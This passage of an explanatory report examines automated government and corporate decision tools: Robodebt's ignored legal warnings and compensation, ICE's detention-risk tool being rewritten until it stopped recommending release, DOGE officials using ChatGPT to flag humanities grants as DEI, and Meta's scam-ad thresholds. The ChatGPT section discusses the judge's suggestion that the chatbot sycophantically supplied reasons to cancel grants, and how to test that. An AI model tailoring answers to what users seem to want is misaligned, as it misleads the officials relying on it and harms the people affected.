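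### What officials knew about the law

Officials received warnings about the scheme from before its approval until it ended. The Royal Commission's overview records most of them. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) covers the testimony of Mark Gladman, a government lawyer, and The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes barrister Peter Hanks's warning.

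| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, said averaging might be inconsistent with the law | Human Services kept developing the scheme |
| February 2015 | A briefing told two ministers that the scheme would need new legislation | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said no legislation was necessary |
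| January 2017 | Gladman called the legal arguments for averaging "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice | The scheme paused for improvements, then resumed with averaging |
| July 2017 | Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a government lawyer passed a summary to the head of Human Services | Averaging continued |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services never obtained a final version or acted on it |
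| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, said averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Human Services also lost cases before a tribunal that hears welfare appeals, where several members cancelled debts because averaged income did not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those people's cases but neither appealed nor changed the system. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

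When a recipient challenged her debt in court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the use of averaged tax data. A second lawsuit ended with the Federal Court declaring that such data could not, by itself, establish a debt.

### Was it an honest mistake?

The Royal Commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission, and its account of some of them is more favourable than the Royal Commission's.

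According to the anti-corruption investigators, staff had long used averaging as a last resort when they could not find better information. The investigators accepted, as the Royal Commission had, that two of the officials who developed Robodebt sincerely believed automating this practice was no different in principle and needed no new law. But staff had searched for evidence before averaging, and Robodebt skipped that search. The officials' belief was also about whether averaging was lawful, and a lawful method can still give the wrong amount.

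The investigators found, on the balance of probabilities, that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. They found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 by saying that the revised scheme would not use averaging, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. They did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

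Wilson's conduct weakens one of the government's main defences. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that Robodebt raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited that report against critics for years. The Ombudsman had seen the 2014 legal warning, but only after pressing for it, and Social Services wrongly claimed that the scheme had since changed to deal with the problem. An approval obtained that way is poor evidence of good faith, although a minister who didn't know this might honestly have relied on it.

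The two inquiries disagreed about Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission said he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why his department no longer thought new legislation was necessary. The anti-corruption investigators accepted that he had relied on his officials, as ministers normally do, and cleared him of corrupt conduct. Morrison welcomed that conclusion in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

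Renée Leon, then head of Human Services, testified that in Robodebt's final months the minister, Stuart Robert, dismissed the Solicitor-General's opinion and said "We will double down". Robert denied this and said he had taken the opinion to the prime minister within hours, according to InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023).

The best argument that Robodebt was an honest mistake comes from Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little proof that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. Murphy wrote this before the Royal Commission had collected its evidence, but the anti-corruption investigators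 quoted him approvingly in 2026, after seeing much of that evidence.

Murphy's choice between a mistake and a conspiracy leaves out a common possibility, which is that an organization makes a mistake and then refuses to correct it. By early 2017, the government's lawyers had questioned averaging, newspapers had reported many false debts, and welfare groups had explained to the minister how averaging caused them. The government kept raising debts this way for nearly three more years, which a mistake in the original design can't explain.

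There is also evidence that officials *set* the direction of the error. The anti-corruption investigators concluded that the scheme could achieve its projected savings only through automatic averaging, and that the departments involved must have understood this. Their conclusion doesn't show that officials wanted false debts, since some may have believed that most people with a mismatch owed something.

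### Refunds and compensation

In the end, the government lost money on Robodebt. In 2020 it agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for $112 million. Evidence from the Royal Commission led to a further claim, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The settlement is worth up to $548.5 million including costs, and about 125,000 people will share the compensation, an average of $3,800 each. SBS puts the scheme's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the written-off debts, so it seems to include money the government had no right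 to collect.

AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the payments are due before the end of 2026. Parliament passed a law in September to protect them from tax and from income tests for benefits. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its own share.

These sums would discourage a government that expected to pay them, but they came due years later, after lawsuits, a change of government and a public inquiry. The officials who promised savings in 2015 did not have to budget for them.

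### What carries over to learned models

Critics can read a written rule and work out whom it will harm. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. A learned model may have no single instruction that can be identified as the mistake, so critics would need to compare its scores with actual outcomes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and considering a body to audit them. Publication alone might have been enough to expose Robodebt, but audits matter more for a learned model.

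Treating silence as proof is just as dangerous with a learned model. An agency could replace MiDAS's matching rules with perfectly calibrated scores and send a letter to everyone it flagged. If it then recorded fraud against everyone who didn't reply, those people would still include innocent people who never saw the letter.

A model trained on past decisions can also repeat their mistakes. Suppose Michigan had trained a model on the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone, labelling each one as fraud. About 85% of those labels would have been wrong. The model would have learned to pick out people whose records conflicted and who hadn't answered a questionnaire. If the agency had tested it on more findings of the same kind, it could have looked very accurate. To discover the fault, the agency would have had to test it on cases that investigators had checked from scratch.

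## The immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

A scoring tool can reproduce patterns in past decisions without machine learning. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain while the government tries to deport them. ICE wrote the scoring rules by hand, and in 2014 it changed them so that the tool's recommendations would more often match the decisions of the supervisors it was meant to guide. In 2017 ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release.

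Refusing claims saves an insurer money, but detaining people cost ICE about $208 per person per night, according to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), the first study to make the tool's rules public. Even so, a mistaken release can embarrass the agency, while a mistaken detention mainly harms the person detained. She may wait weeks in jail for an immigration judge to consider bond, a payment to guarantee that she will come to court, and she gets a hearing only if she asks for one.

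### How the tool scored people

ICE was using the tool nationwide by the end of January 2013, and it covered at least 350,000 people a year. The law requires ICE to detain some of them, such as people with certain convictions. ICE can choose whether to detain the others, and the Supreme Court has accepted detaining them on the grounds that they might be dangerous or might miss their hearings. The tool scored each person on both risks.

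The danger score came mostly from criminal records. A recent conviction added between 2 points (lowest severity) and 7 (highest), and older ones usually counted for less. The flight score came mostly from an interview. In the first version, a final deportation order that nobody was appealing added 5 points, having a US citizen child took off 2, and having a lawyer took off 1. The tool converted each total into a low, medium or high risk level and combined the two levels into a recommendation. Evans and Koulish reconstructed three versions of this step for people ICE was free to release.

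| Danger | Flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, offer bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
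| Medium | High | Detain, offer bond | Detain, offer bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Detain, offer bond | Detain, offer bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Detain, offer bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Detain, offer bond | Detain | Detain |

A supervisor made the final decision and had to give a written reason for overriding the tool's recommendation. If the tool made no recommendation and left the decision to the supervisor, the supervisor did not have to give a written reason.

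Reformers had hoped the tool would reduce detention, but it rarely recommended release even at the start. In early 2013, it recommended release for 0.8% of people, while supervisors released 10%.

### Fitting the tool to its supervisors

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding the tool 25% of the time, most often because it recommended bond for people in a fast-track deportation procedure for which the law requires detention. ICE corrected the tool's rule.

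The second most common cause was drunk driving. In about 30% of cases that involved it, supervisors refused the bond that the tool recommended. Some field offices never offered these people bond, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. A national tool could have settled that disagreement with evidence about how many of these people later missed hearings or committed crimes. Instead, the designers planned to check whether the scores matched ICE policy and change them if they didn't.

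In January 2014, ICE changed many of the scores at once. It told field offices in a memo that the new rules would fit its priorities and the decisions its staff were already making, and that it expected fewer overrides as a result. Among other changes, ICE raised most drug possession offences from 2 points to 4 and lowered the top of the low-danger range from 4 points to 3. Either change alone would have left someone with one recent possession conviction at low danger, but together they moved that person to medium, where the tool never recommended release.

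Some changes were more lenient. ICE halved the points for petty theft and gave more weight to family and a settled home. The tool also began recommending release for people rated a low danger and a medium flight risk. But Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based any of the changes on what people did after release. They had asked for the evidence behind the scores and received none.

Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people and supervisors detain 40 of them. The override rate is 40%, and an auditor can read the supervisors' written reasons for all 40. If the designers then change the scores so that the tool recommends detention for those 40, the override rate falls to zero. The same people are still detained, but there are no written reasons to audit. The same happens if the tool leaves the 40 cases to the supervisor. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that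 a tool is any good, just as Colossus's payment rate of 1.00 showed only that the software agreed with Allstate.

Overrides can still be useful evidence, as the fast-track cases show. Supervisors also knew things the tool ignored, such as how long someone had lived in the country legally. But an override shows only that the tool and a supervisor disagreed, and somebody still has to find out which was right. Nobody can observe whether detained people would have fled, which is the selective-labels problem. Some offices did offer bond to drunk drivers, and ICE could have learned something by tracking what those drivers did next.

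*The Human Factor*, a study of the tool's overrides, found that officials' bias towards detention rose and fell with the election cycle. This is another reason not to treat supervisors' decisions as the correct answer, since a tool fitted to them could also learn this pattern.

### Points that did not measure risk

When ICE decided whether to detain someone, a drunk-driving charge that led to an arrest by ICE added 7 danger points, as many as intentional homicide, even though ICE initially classed drunk driving as a low-severity crime. ICE dropped the 7 points and scored the offence by its ordinary severity when deciding how secure a detained person's housing should be. If ICE thought that releasing a drunk driver was riskier than housing one in a low-security unit, it could have set a stricter threshold for release instead of hiding that choice in an inflated danger score.

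The flight score changed even more in February 2015. The Obama administration had announced that it would concentrate on deporting recent arrivals, among others, and ICE rewrote the score to match. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, while the score ignored a history of absconding. A woman who lives with close family, has a child who is a citizen and has been at her current address for six months would have 3 points taken off for those ties. If two such women crossed the border, one in December 2013 and the other a few weeks later, the first would score −3, a low flight risk, and the second 11, a high one.

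A government can choose whom to deport first, but Evans and Koulish argue that being a priority for deportation doesn't make someone likely to run away, and that detention on this basis is unconstitutional. Calling every recent arrival a "high flight risk" also comes close to pretext, because flight risk wasn't the real reason for detention. ICE was open with its staff about the real reason, in a guide that listed the new priorities next to the recommendations they would usually produce. But detained people, their lawyers and immigration judges never saw the risk levels or the rules behind them.

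### The end of release recommendations

The Trump administration issued an executive order on immigration enforcement in January 2017. That June, ICE removed the last square of the grid that led to a recommendation of release. In a statement quoted by Defense One (2018), the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it had removed the "release" recommendation to bring ICE's processes into line with the order.

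A later lawsuit made the effect in New York well known. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that, according to the complaint, ICE's New York office released about 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 3% afterwards. The figures come from *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), an analysis of ICE's records that a former civil-liberties lawyer prepared for the plaintiffs. The 47% includes 7% who were offered bond rather than released outright, but the 3% leaves out another 1% who were offered bond. Counting only outright releases, the rate fell from 40% to 3%, and with bond offers included it fell from 47% to about 4%. Hausman's yearly figures for people with low danger and low flight risk show that the fall began before June 2017.

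| Year | Low-risk cases | Tool recommended release | Released | Offered bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 | 23 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 36 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 1 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 0 | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 33 | 3 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 96% |

Subtracting the earlier years from Hausman's totals leaves the months just before the change, January to 5 June 2017. In that period, the tool recommended release in 148 of 155 low-risk cases, but officials released 31 people, or 20%. So half of the fall in the release rate from 40% happened while the tool was still recommending release for nearly everyone in this group.

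ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond in February 2015, but the tool had never recommended bond for low-risk people. Bond offers to them still fell from 36 in 2014 to 1 in 2015, which is further evidence that something besides the recommendations had changed.

In 2018 the new version did not recommend release in any of the 163 low-risk cases in New York. It recommended detention in 19 and left the other 144 to a supervisor. Officials detained 158 of the 163, so in most of these cases a person chose detention, without having to explain why.

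In February 2017, the department also told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, and ICE began arresting more people without criminal records. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that supervisors' override rate for people rated low danger in New York rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May, then dropped once the new version came into use. Koulish and Evans conclude that the overrides drove the change to the tool. The department attributed the change to the executive order, which could also have caused the overrides.

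The June version also changed the flight scores. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports that, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the new version rated longstanding residents as high flight risks. The New York numbers fit this claim, since low-risk cases fell from about 30 a month to about 13 after the change, even though ICE was arresting more people without criminal records. If the lawyers are right, the 3% applies to a smaller and more strictly selected group than the 40%.

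*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) gives the best estimate of the tool's own effect by comparing decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017. The share of all decisions that led to release or bond fell from around 10% to around 5%. The executive order and the February instructions were months old by then, so they can't easily explain such a sudden drop. Hausman can't say how much of it came from removing the release recommendation and how much from the new flight scores. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The software change explains only part of what happened to low-risk people in New York.

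### "Staff can override it"

ICE replied that its staff could override the tool, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. Hausman found that before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Afterwards, officers disagreed with the tool slightly more often, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. He suggests that ICE officers, unlike judges who set bail, may lack the independence to disagree with the tool.

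ICE also said that the tool could still recommend bond, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. In New York, it never did so in the 11,185 decisions after 13 February 2015.

Two detained men sued in 2020, alleging that the New York office had a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. A senior ICE official there denied this under oath. He said that staff considered each case individually, that released people were increasingly missing their hearings, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 were of people with convictions or pending charges. Those arrests might explain a low overall release rate, but not why ICE detained nearly everyone its own tool had rated low on both risks.

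In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein concluded from the release figures that the policy probably existed, and he granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020. This finding was preliminary, and the case settled in 2022. ICE agreed to consider each person for release but continued to deny that it had ever had such a policy.

The release rate did not recover. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court, alleging that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. On 7 August, Hellerstein ordered ICE to obey the settlement. By his figures, which City Limits reports, 0.8% of cases since March 2022 had ended in release and 0.4% in an offer of bond. The Biden administration was in office for nearly all of that time, so near-total detention in New York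 continued after the administration that removed the release recommendation had left office. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* says that ICE must agree a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and that court monitoring will last an extra day for each day ICE fails to comply.

The 2025 order concerns how officials decide, and no newer scoring rules for the tool appear to be public. The tool may also matter less now. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Says DHS Violated Order on Warrantless Immigration Arrests* reports that the current administration has moved to put more immigrants into mandatory detention. Under the rules that Evans and Koulish obtained, the tool generally recommended detention for people in that category, no matter how low their risk was.

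### How the rules became public

Evans, Koulish and three colleagues requested the tool's rules in 2014 under the Freedom of Information Act. The department replied that it had no records describing how the tool scored risk. They sued, and signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before the Trump administration took office. The department eventually released more than 1,700 pages, a spreadsheet showing every rule and score and how they changed over time, and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. The New York Civil Liberties Union filed a separate request in 2018 and also had to sue to get the New York decisions.

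These records make the case much clearer than EviCore's "dial", where the evidence for changes to the cut-off comes from anonymous former employees. The spreadsheet shows that ICE lowered the limit for low danger from 4 points to 3, and the memo gives the reason, so nobody had to infer the change from detention rates using statistical tests. Together with the department's statement about 2017, the records show that ICE set the direction of the tool's recommendations. They can't show how much the recommendations changed what officials did, which is why Hausman's comparison was still necessary. The spreadsheet also stops before the 2017 version, so the new flight scores are harder to examine.

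The records also exposed what looks like a plain mistake. The tool treated violating a protection order, such as one issued in a domestic violence case, as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not included it among those grounds. Evans and Koulish think thousands of people may have been denied bond because of the error. It seems to have gone unchecked for years because the people who could have challenged the rule could not see it.

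## Flags that supply a reason: ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

ICE tilted its tool by rewriting detailed scoring rules over several years. In March 2025, two federal officials flagged hundreds of grants for possible cancellation within three weeks by asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, one short question. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

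The officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January. Scholarly associations, writers and researchers sued. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on 7 May 2026, gives the fullest account of what happened, drawing on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

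DOGE lost nothing when a flag was wrong. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing by one of the groups that sued, Cavanaugh reported savings from cancelled grants to DOGE's leaders every week. Grant holders lost their funding. The philosopher Katalin Balog says she had to take leave from teaching as a condition of her $60,000 fellowship, which the government cancelled three months into the year it covered.

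### From staff ratings to termination lists

In January 2025, executive orders told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable ("N/A").

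Fox had started his own search before he and Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders on 12 March. He looked for words such as "gay", "indigenous" and "equality" in grant descriptions and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Neither man had experience of awarding grants or judging humanities research.

The next day, the agency sent them the staff ratings. The American Council of Learned Societies says that Fox marked every grant the staff had flagged as DEI, then turned to the 1,162 they had rated N/A. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

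He copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. DOGE then considered roughly 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and cancelled most of those too. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, could suggest grants to save, but not if they had a DEI label. DOGE wrote the termination letters and sent them under McDonald's name.

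### What pushed the answers towards "yes"

The words "at all" set the threshold close to zero. One of the executive orders used a much narrower test, asking agencies to identify funding to "provide or advance" DEI. A history of segregation relates to DEI in some way, but it doesn't necessarily promote a DEI programme. Without a definition of DEI, ChatGPT could also count almost any mention of culture, identity or access as related to it.

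One of the flagged grants would have helped a whaling museum design displays for a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. The grant's description included the phrase "inclusive, inquiry-based and impactful experience". ChatGPT answered yes because an inclusive experience was "aligned with DEI principles". A museum can call an exhibition inclusive because it suits many kinds of visitor, but the question was only whether the grant had some relation to DEI, and the word "inclusive" was enough for a yes.

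ChatGPT also had little information about each grant. It was given only the descriptions in the spreadsheet, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not look at the grant applications or project websites. A short description can lead to a wrong no by leaving out DEI content, as well as to a wrong yes. But when any relation to DEI counts, a stray phrase can produce a yes, whatever else the description says. Such phrases were likely because Congress had told the agency to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions.

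A broad question and a thin description don't explain every mistake. Another grant was for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. The description was fairly detailed and had no obvious link to DEI. ChatGPT still answered yes, summarized the industry's influence on city officials, and added "#DEI" without explaining the connection.

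McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. She thought it "would hardly be surprising", and pointed to the lack of reasoning in many of the answers, but she did not find that it had happened.

There are reasons to doubt that Fox's preference influenced ChatGPT's answers. The question didn't indicate which answer he preferred, and if he started a new conversation for each grant, ChatGPT had no earlier requests from which to infer it. ChatGPT also answered "No" for many grants, including one for veterans and other people in West Texas to discuss literature about war. The required format could have produced some of the bad explanations. ChatGPT generates its answers from beginning to end, so unless it worked through a description first, it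 had to justify a "Yes" it had already written.

An investigator could separate these causes by rerunning the same descriptions and changing one thing at a time. If asking about a project's main purpose produced fewer flags, the original wording was too broad. If giving ChatGPT the full applications produced fewer flags, the descriptions had too little detail. To test for sycophancy, the investigator could keep the original question but add that the user hoped to save the grants. The results would be most convincing with the version of ChatGPT that Fox used, if it is still available.

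The order of the checks also favoured cancellation. Fox asked ChatGPT only about grants that staff had cleared, so its answers could add grants to DOGE's list but never remove any. Suppose 1,000 grants have nothing to do with DEI, staff wrongly flag 50 of them, and ChatGPT wrongly flags 20% of those it checks. Fox's method adds 190 wrong flags from the remaining 950, making 240 in all. If he had asked ChatGPT about the 50 and kept only those it also flagged, about 10 wrong flags would have remained, though this method would also have missed more grants that did promote DEI.

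### Where the 97% comes from

DOGE listed 97% of the agency's grants for cancellation, with or without a DEI label. Some reports gave the mistaken impression that ChatGPT had flagged nearly all the grants. devtake's *A judge killed DOGE's grant purge*, for example, says that the two officials used ChatGPT to flag 97% of them as DEI.

McMahon reports that the cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants and that about 40 were spared. Of the listed grants, 1,057 had a DEI label.

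| Grants awarded under Biden | Listed for cancellation | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled DEI | 1,057 | 0 |
| Not labelled DEI | about 420 | about 40 |
| Total | about 1,477 | about 40 |

Of the 1,517 grants, 1,477 (97%) were listed for cancellation. ChatGPT can't have flagged that large a share of the 1,162 grants it saw. The 1,057 labels include those from NEH staff, and even if ChatGPT had supplied all of them, it would have flagged only 91% of its grants.

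The true share was probably much lower. If the 1,162 grants were part of the same 1,517, staff had flagged the other 355. ChatGPT would then account for the remaining 702 labels, about 60% of the grants Fox gave it. This estimate is rough because the totals are approximate and may not cover exactly the same grants.

The 60% figure is also not an error rate, because some of the grants were really connected to subjects that people commonly associate with DEI, and nobody has published an independent review of all 1,162. The opinion gives many examples of absurd answers, but the plaintiffs and the judge had good reason to pick the worst ones.

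The table also shows that a "No" gave a grant little protection. DOGE listed about 91% of the grants without a DEI label for cancellation, compared with 100% of those with one. McDonald could not rescue a grant that had the label, but most grants would probably have been cancelled even without it. The label also put a reason next to the grant's name.

### Evidence of pretext

DOGE wanted to cancel the grants before it had most of the reasons. On 12 March, before seeing the staff ratings, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million still unspent, which Cavanaugh said the government could "presumably" claw back. McDonald later testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate". Fox testified that he reviewed the N/A grants to find more to terminate, and that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate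 to DEI.

McDonald, the head of the agency, objected on 1 April. In an email that the American Council of Learned Societies quotes, he told Fox that the agency considered the N/A projects "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose written rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice and kept the flags.

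McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. When lawyers later showed him examples, he said several made no sense. Fox had also told him, the day before his email, that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh admitted in testimony that there had been no such pressure from the White House, and called the claim a "time pressure tactic".

The termination letters gave yet another set of reasons. One version, which didn't mention DEI, said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms. The claim of noncompliance is the clearest case of pretext, because McMahon found that DOGE had not examined whether individual recipients were complying.

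The government's first official record of the decision contained only 27 documents, none of which explained how DOGE had chosen the grants or mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. She concluded that the government had not searched for them in good faith and had misrepresented the first set as complete.

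That doesn't prove that someone left ChatGPT out to hide it. The plaintiffs also accused McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh of failing to preserve messages on Signal, an app that can delete them automatically. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that McDonald testified he had set his messages to disappear within days. McMahon criticized the officials' record-keeping but refused to impose sanctions, because the plaintiffs had not shown that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence, and they had won without the messages.

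It is harder to say whether the DEI labels themselves were a pretext. The government told the court it had ended grants because of their perceived relation to DEI, and Fox defended some of the labels under oath. He agreed, for instance, that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people after the Civil War, was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". McMahon treated hostility to DEI as a real reason for cancelling the labelled grants, alongside a wish to end Biden-era awards.

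For some grants, Fox believed the label was right, however broad his idea of DEI. The case for pretext is stronger for grants like the plastics history, where ChatGPT's explanation gave no connection to DEI and DOGE used it anyway. Fox could not have been relying on the explanation's quality, and the government could not identify any grant that he had saved after disagreeing with a "Yes" from ChatGPT.

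### The government's "chosen instrument"

In court, the government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. It said Fox had used the chatbot only to bring out relevant context in the descriptions, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". That would have been a reasonable account of the process if a person had read the answers critically and then made up his own mind.

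McMahon rejected the argument because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and there was no evidence of any meaningful review. ChatGPT was therefore "the Government's chosen instrument", and its classifications became the government's when officials used them to cancel grants. She added that lawyers caught filing case citations invented by AI could have made the same excuse, but that most of them had accepted their punishment instead.

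This mattered most for the discrimination claim. Unequal results alone don't usually prove a violation of the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A plaintiff generally needs to show that officials sorted people by a characteristic such as race, or acted with a discriminatory purpose. ChatGPT explicitly used such characteristics in its explanations. It flagged a biography because its subject was "a Black lawyer and jurist", and it flagged discussions about Chinese American veterans although it had cleared the West Texas veterans' programme. Once the court attributed these explanations to the government, the column DOGE had created to justify the cancellations became evidence against it. A numerical score alone would have been much harder to use this way.

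The ruling also relied on other evidence of what the officials intended. Fox had searched for terms such as "gay" and "tribal" before using ChatGPT, and he later said that he agreed with several of its answers. He also admitted doing nothing to make sure that how ChatGPT interpreted DEI would not discriminate by race. The case would be harder if an official had asked a neutral question, did not know that the model was sorting by race, and had checked its answers with some care. McMahon wrote broadly that the government cannot treat AI output as the act of an independent party, but a court with those facts might still disagree about purpose. McMahon's ruling is a trial court decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

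### The other grounds and the appeals

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Authority.** Congress gave the power over these grants to the agency's chairperson and gave DOGE none, so DOGE could not lawfully decide which ones to end.
- **Free speech.** The grants support the recipients' own expression, and the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes a viewpoint or associates them with a political opponent.
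- **Equal protection.** DOGE used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants, without an adequate justification.

None of these grounds required her to measure how often ChatGPT was wrong. She wrote that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the DEI label led to cancellation either way. Even if ChatGPT had made no mistakes, the free-speech violation would have remained and DOGE would still have had no authority. She did not decide the separate claim that the process was arbitrary under the law on federal agencies' decisions. Deciding it might have led her to look more closely at the quality of the flags.

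The judge declared the cancellations void, permanently barred the government from enforcing them, and ordered it to notify everyone affected. The Authors Guild, which brought one of the two lawsuits, says the order covers all 1,400-plus recipients because its case was a class action. But the order does not make the government pay the grants immediately. Recipients who want a court to order payment may have to sue again, in a court that handles contract claims against the government.

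The government had 60 days to appeal, and PBS reported on the evening of the ruling that it was unclear whether it planned to. An appeals court could uphold the result on the ground of authority alone, without deciding whether the government was responsible for ChatGPT's answers. The American Council of Learned Societies was already pursuing a separate appeal, set for argument on 29 May 2026, over the closure of the agency's offices and programmes.

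## Meta's thresholds for scam advertisements and for removing comments

DOGE needed almost no evidence to label a grant as DEI, whereas Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. In October 2023, however, Meta began hiding Instagram comments from the Palestinian territories when its software estimated only a 25% chance that they broke the rules. Advertisers, including dishonest ones, pay Meta, and people who write comments don't. Money is one possible explanation for both thresholds, but each also has a serious defence.

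### How Meta treated suspected fraudsters

The 95% figure comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in a series of articles from November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the series. In late 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. These earned Meta about $7 billion a year. A broader estimate, which included ads for illegal gambling and other banned products, was 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

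Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be a fraudster, and Meta banned those that scored 95% or more. If an advertiser scored lower but still looked suspicious, Meta let it keep advertising but charged it more, a policy called "penalty bids".

Advertisers on Meta compete in auctions. In a simplified auction, the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the next bidder. Suppose a suspected fraudster bids $10 to show an ad, and Meta deducts a $3 penalty from that bid before comparing it with the others.

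| Best honest bid | Result without the penalty | Result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | Suspect wins and pays $6 | Suspect wins and pays $9 |
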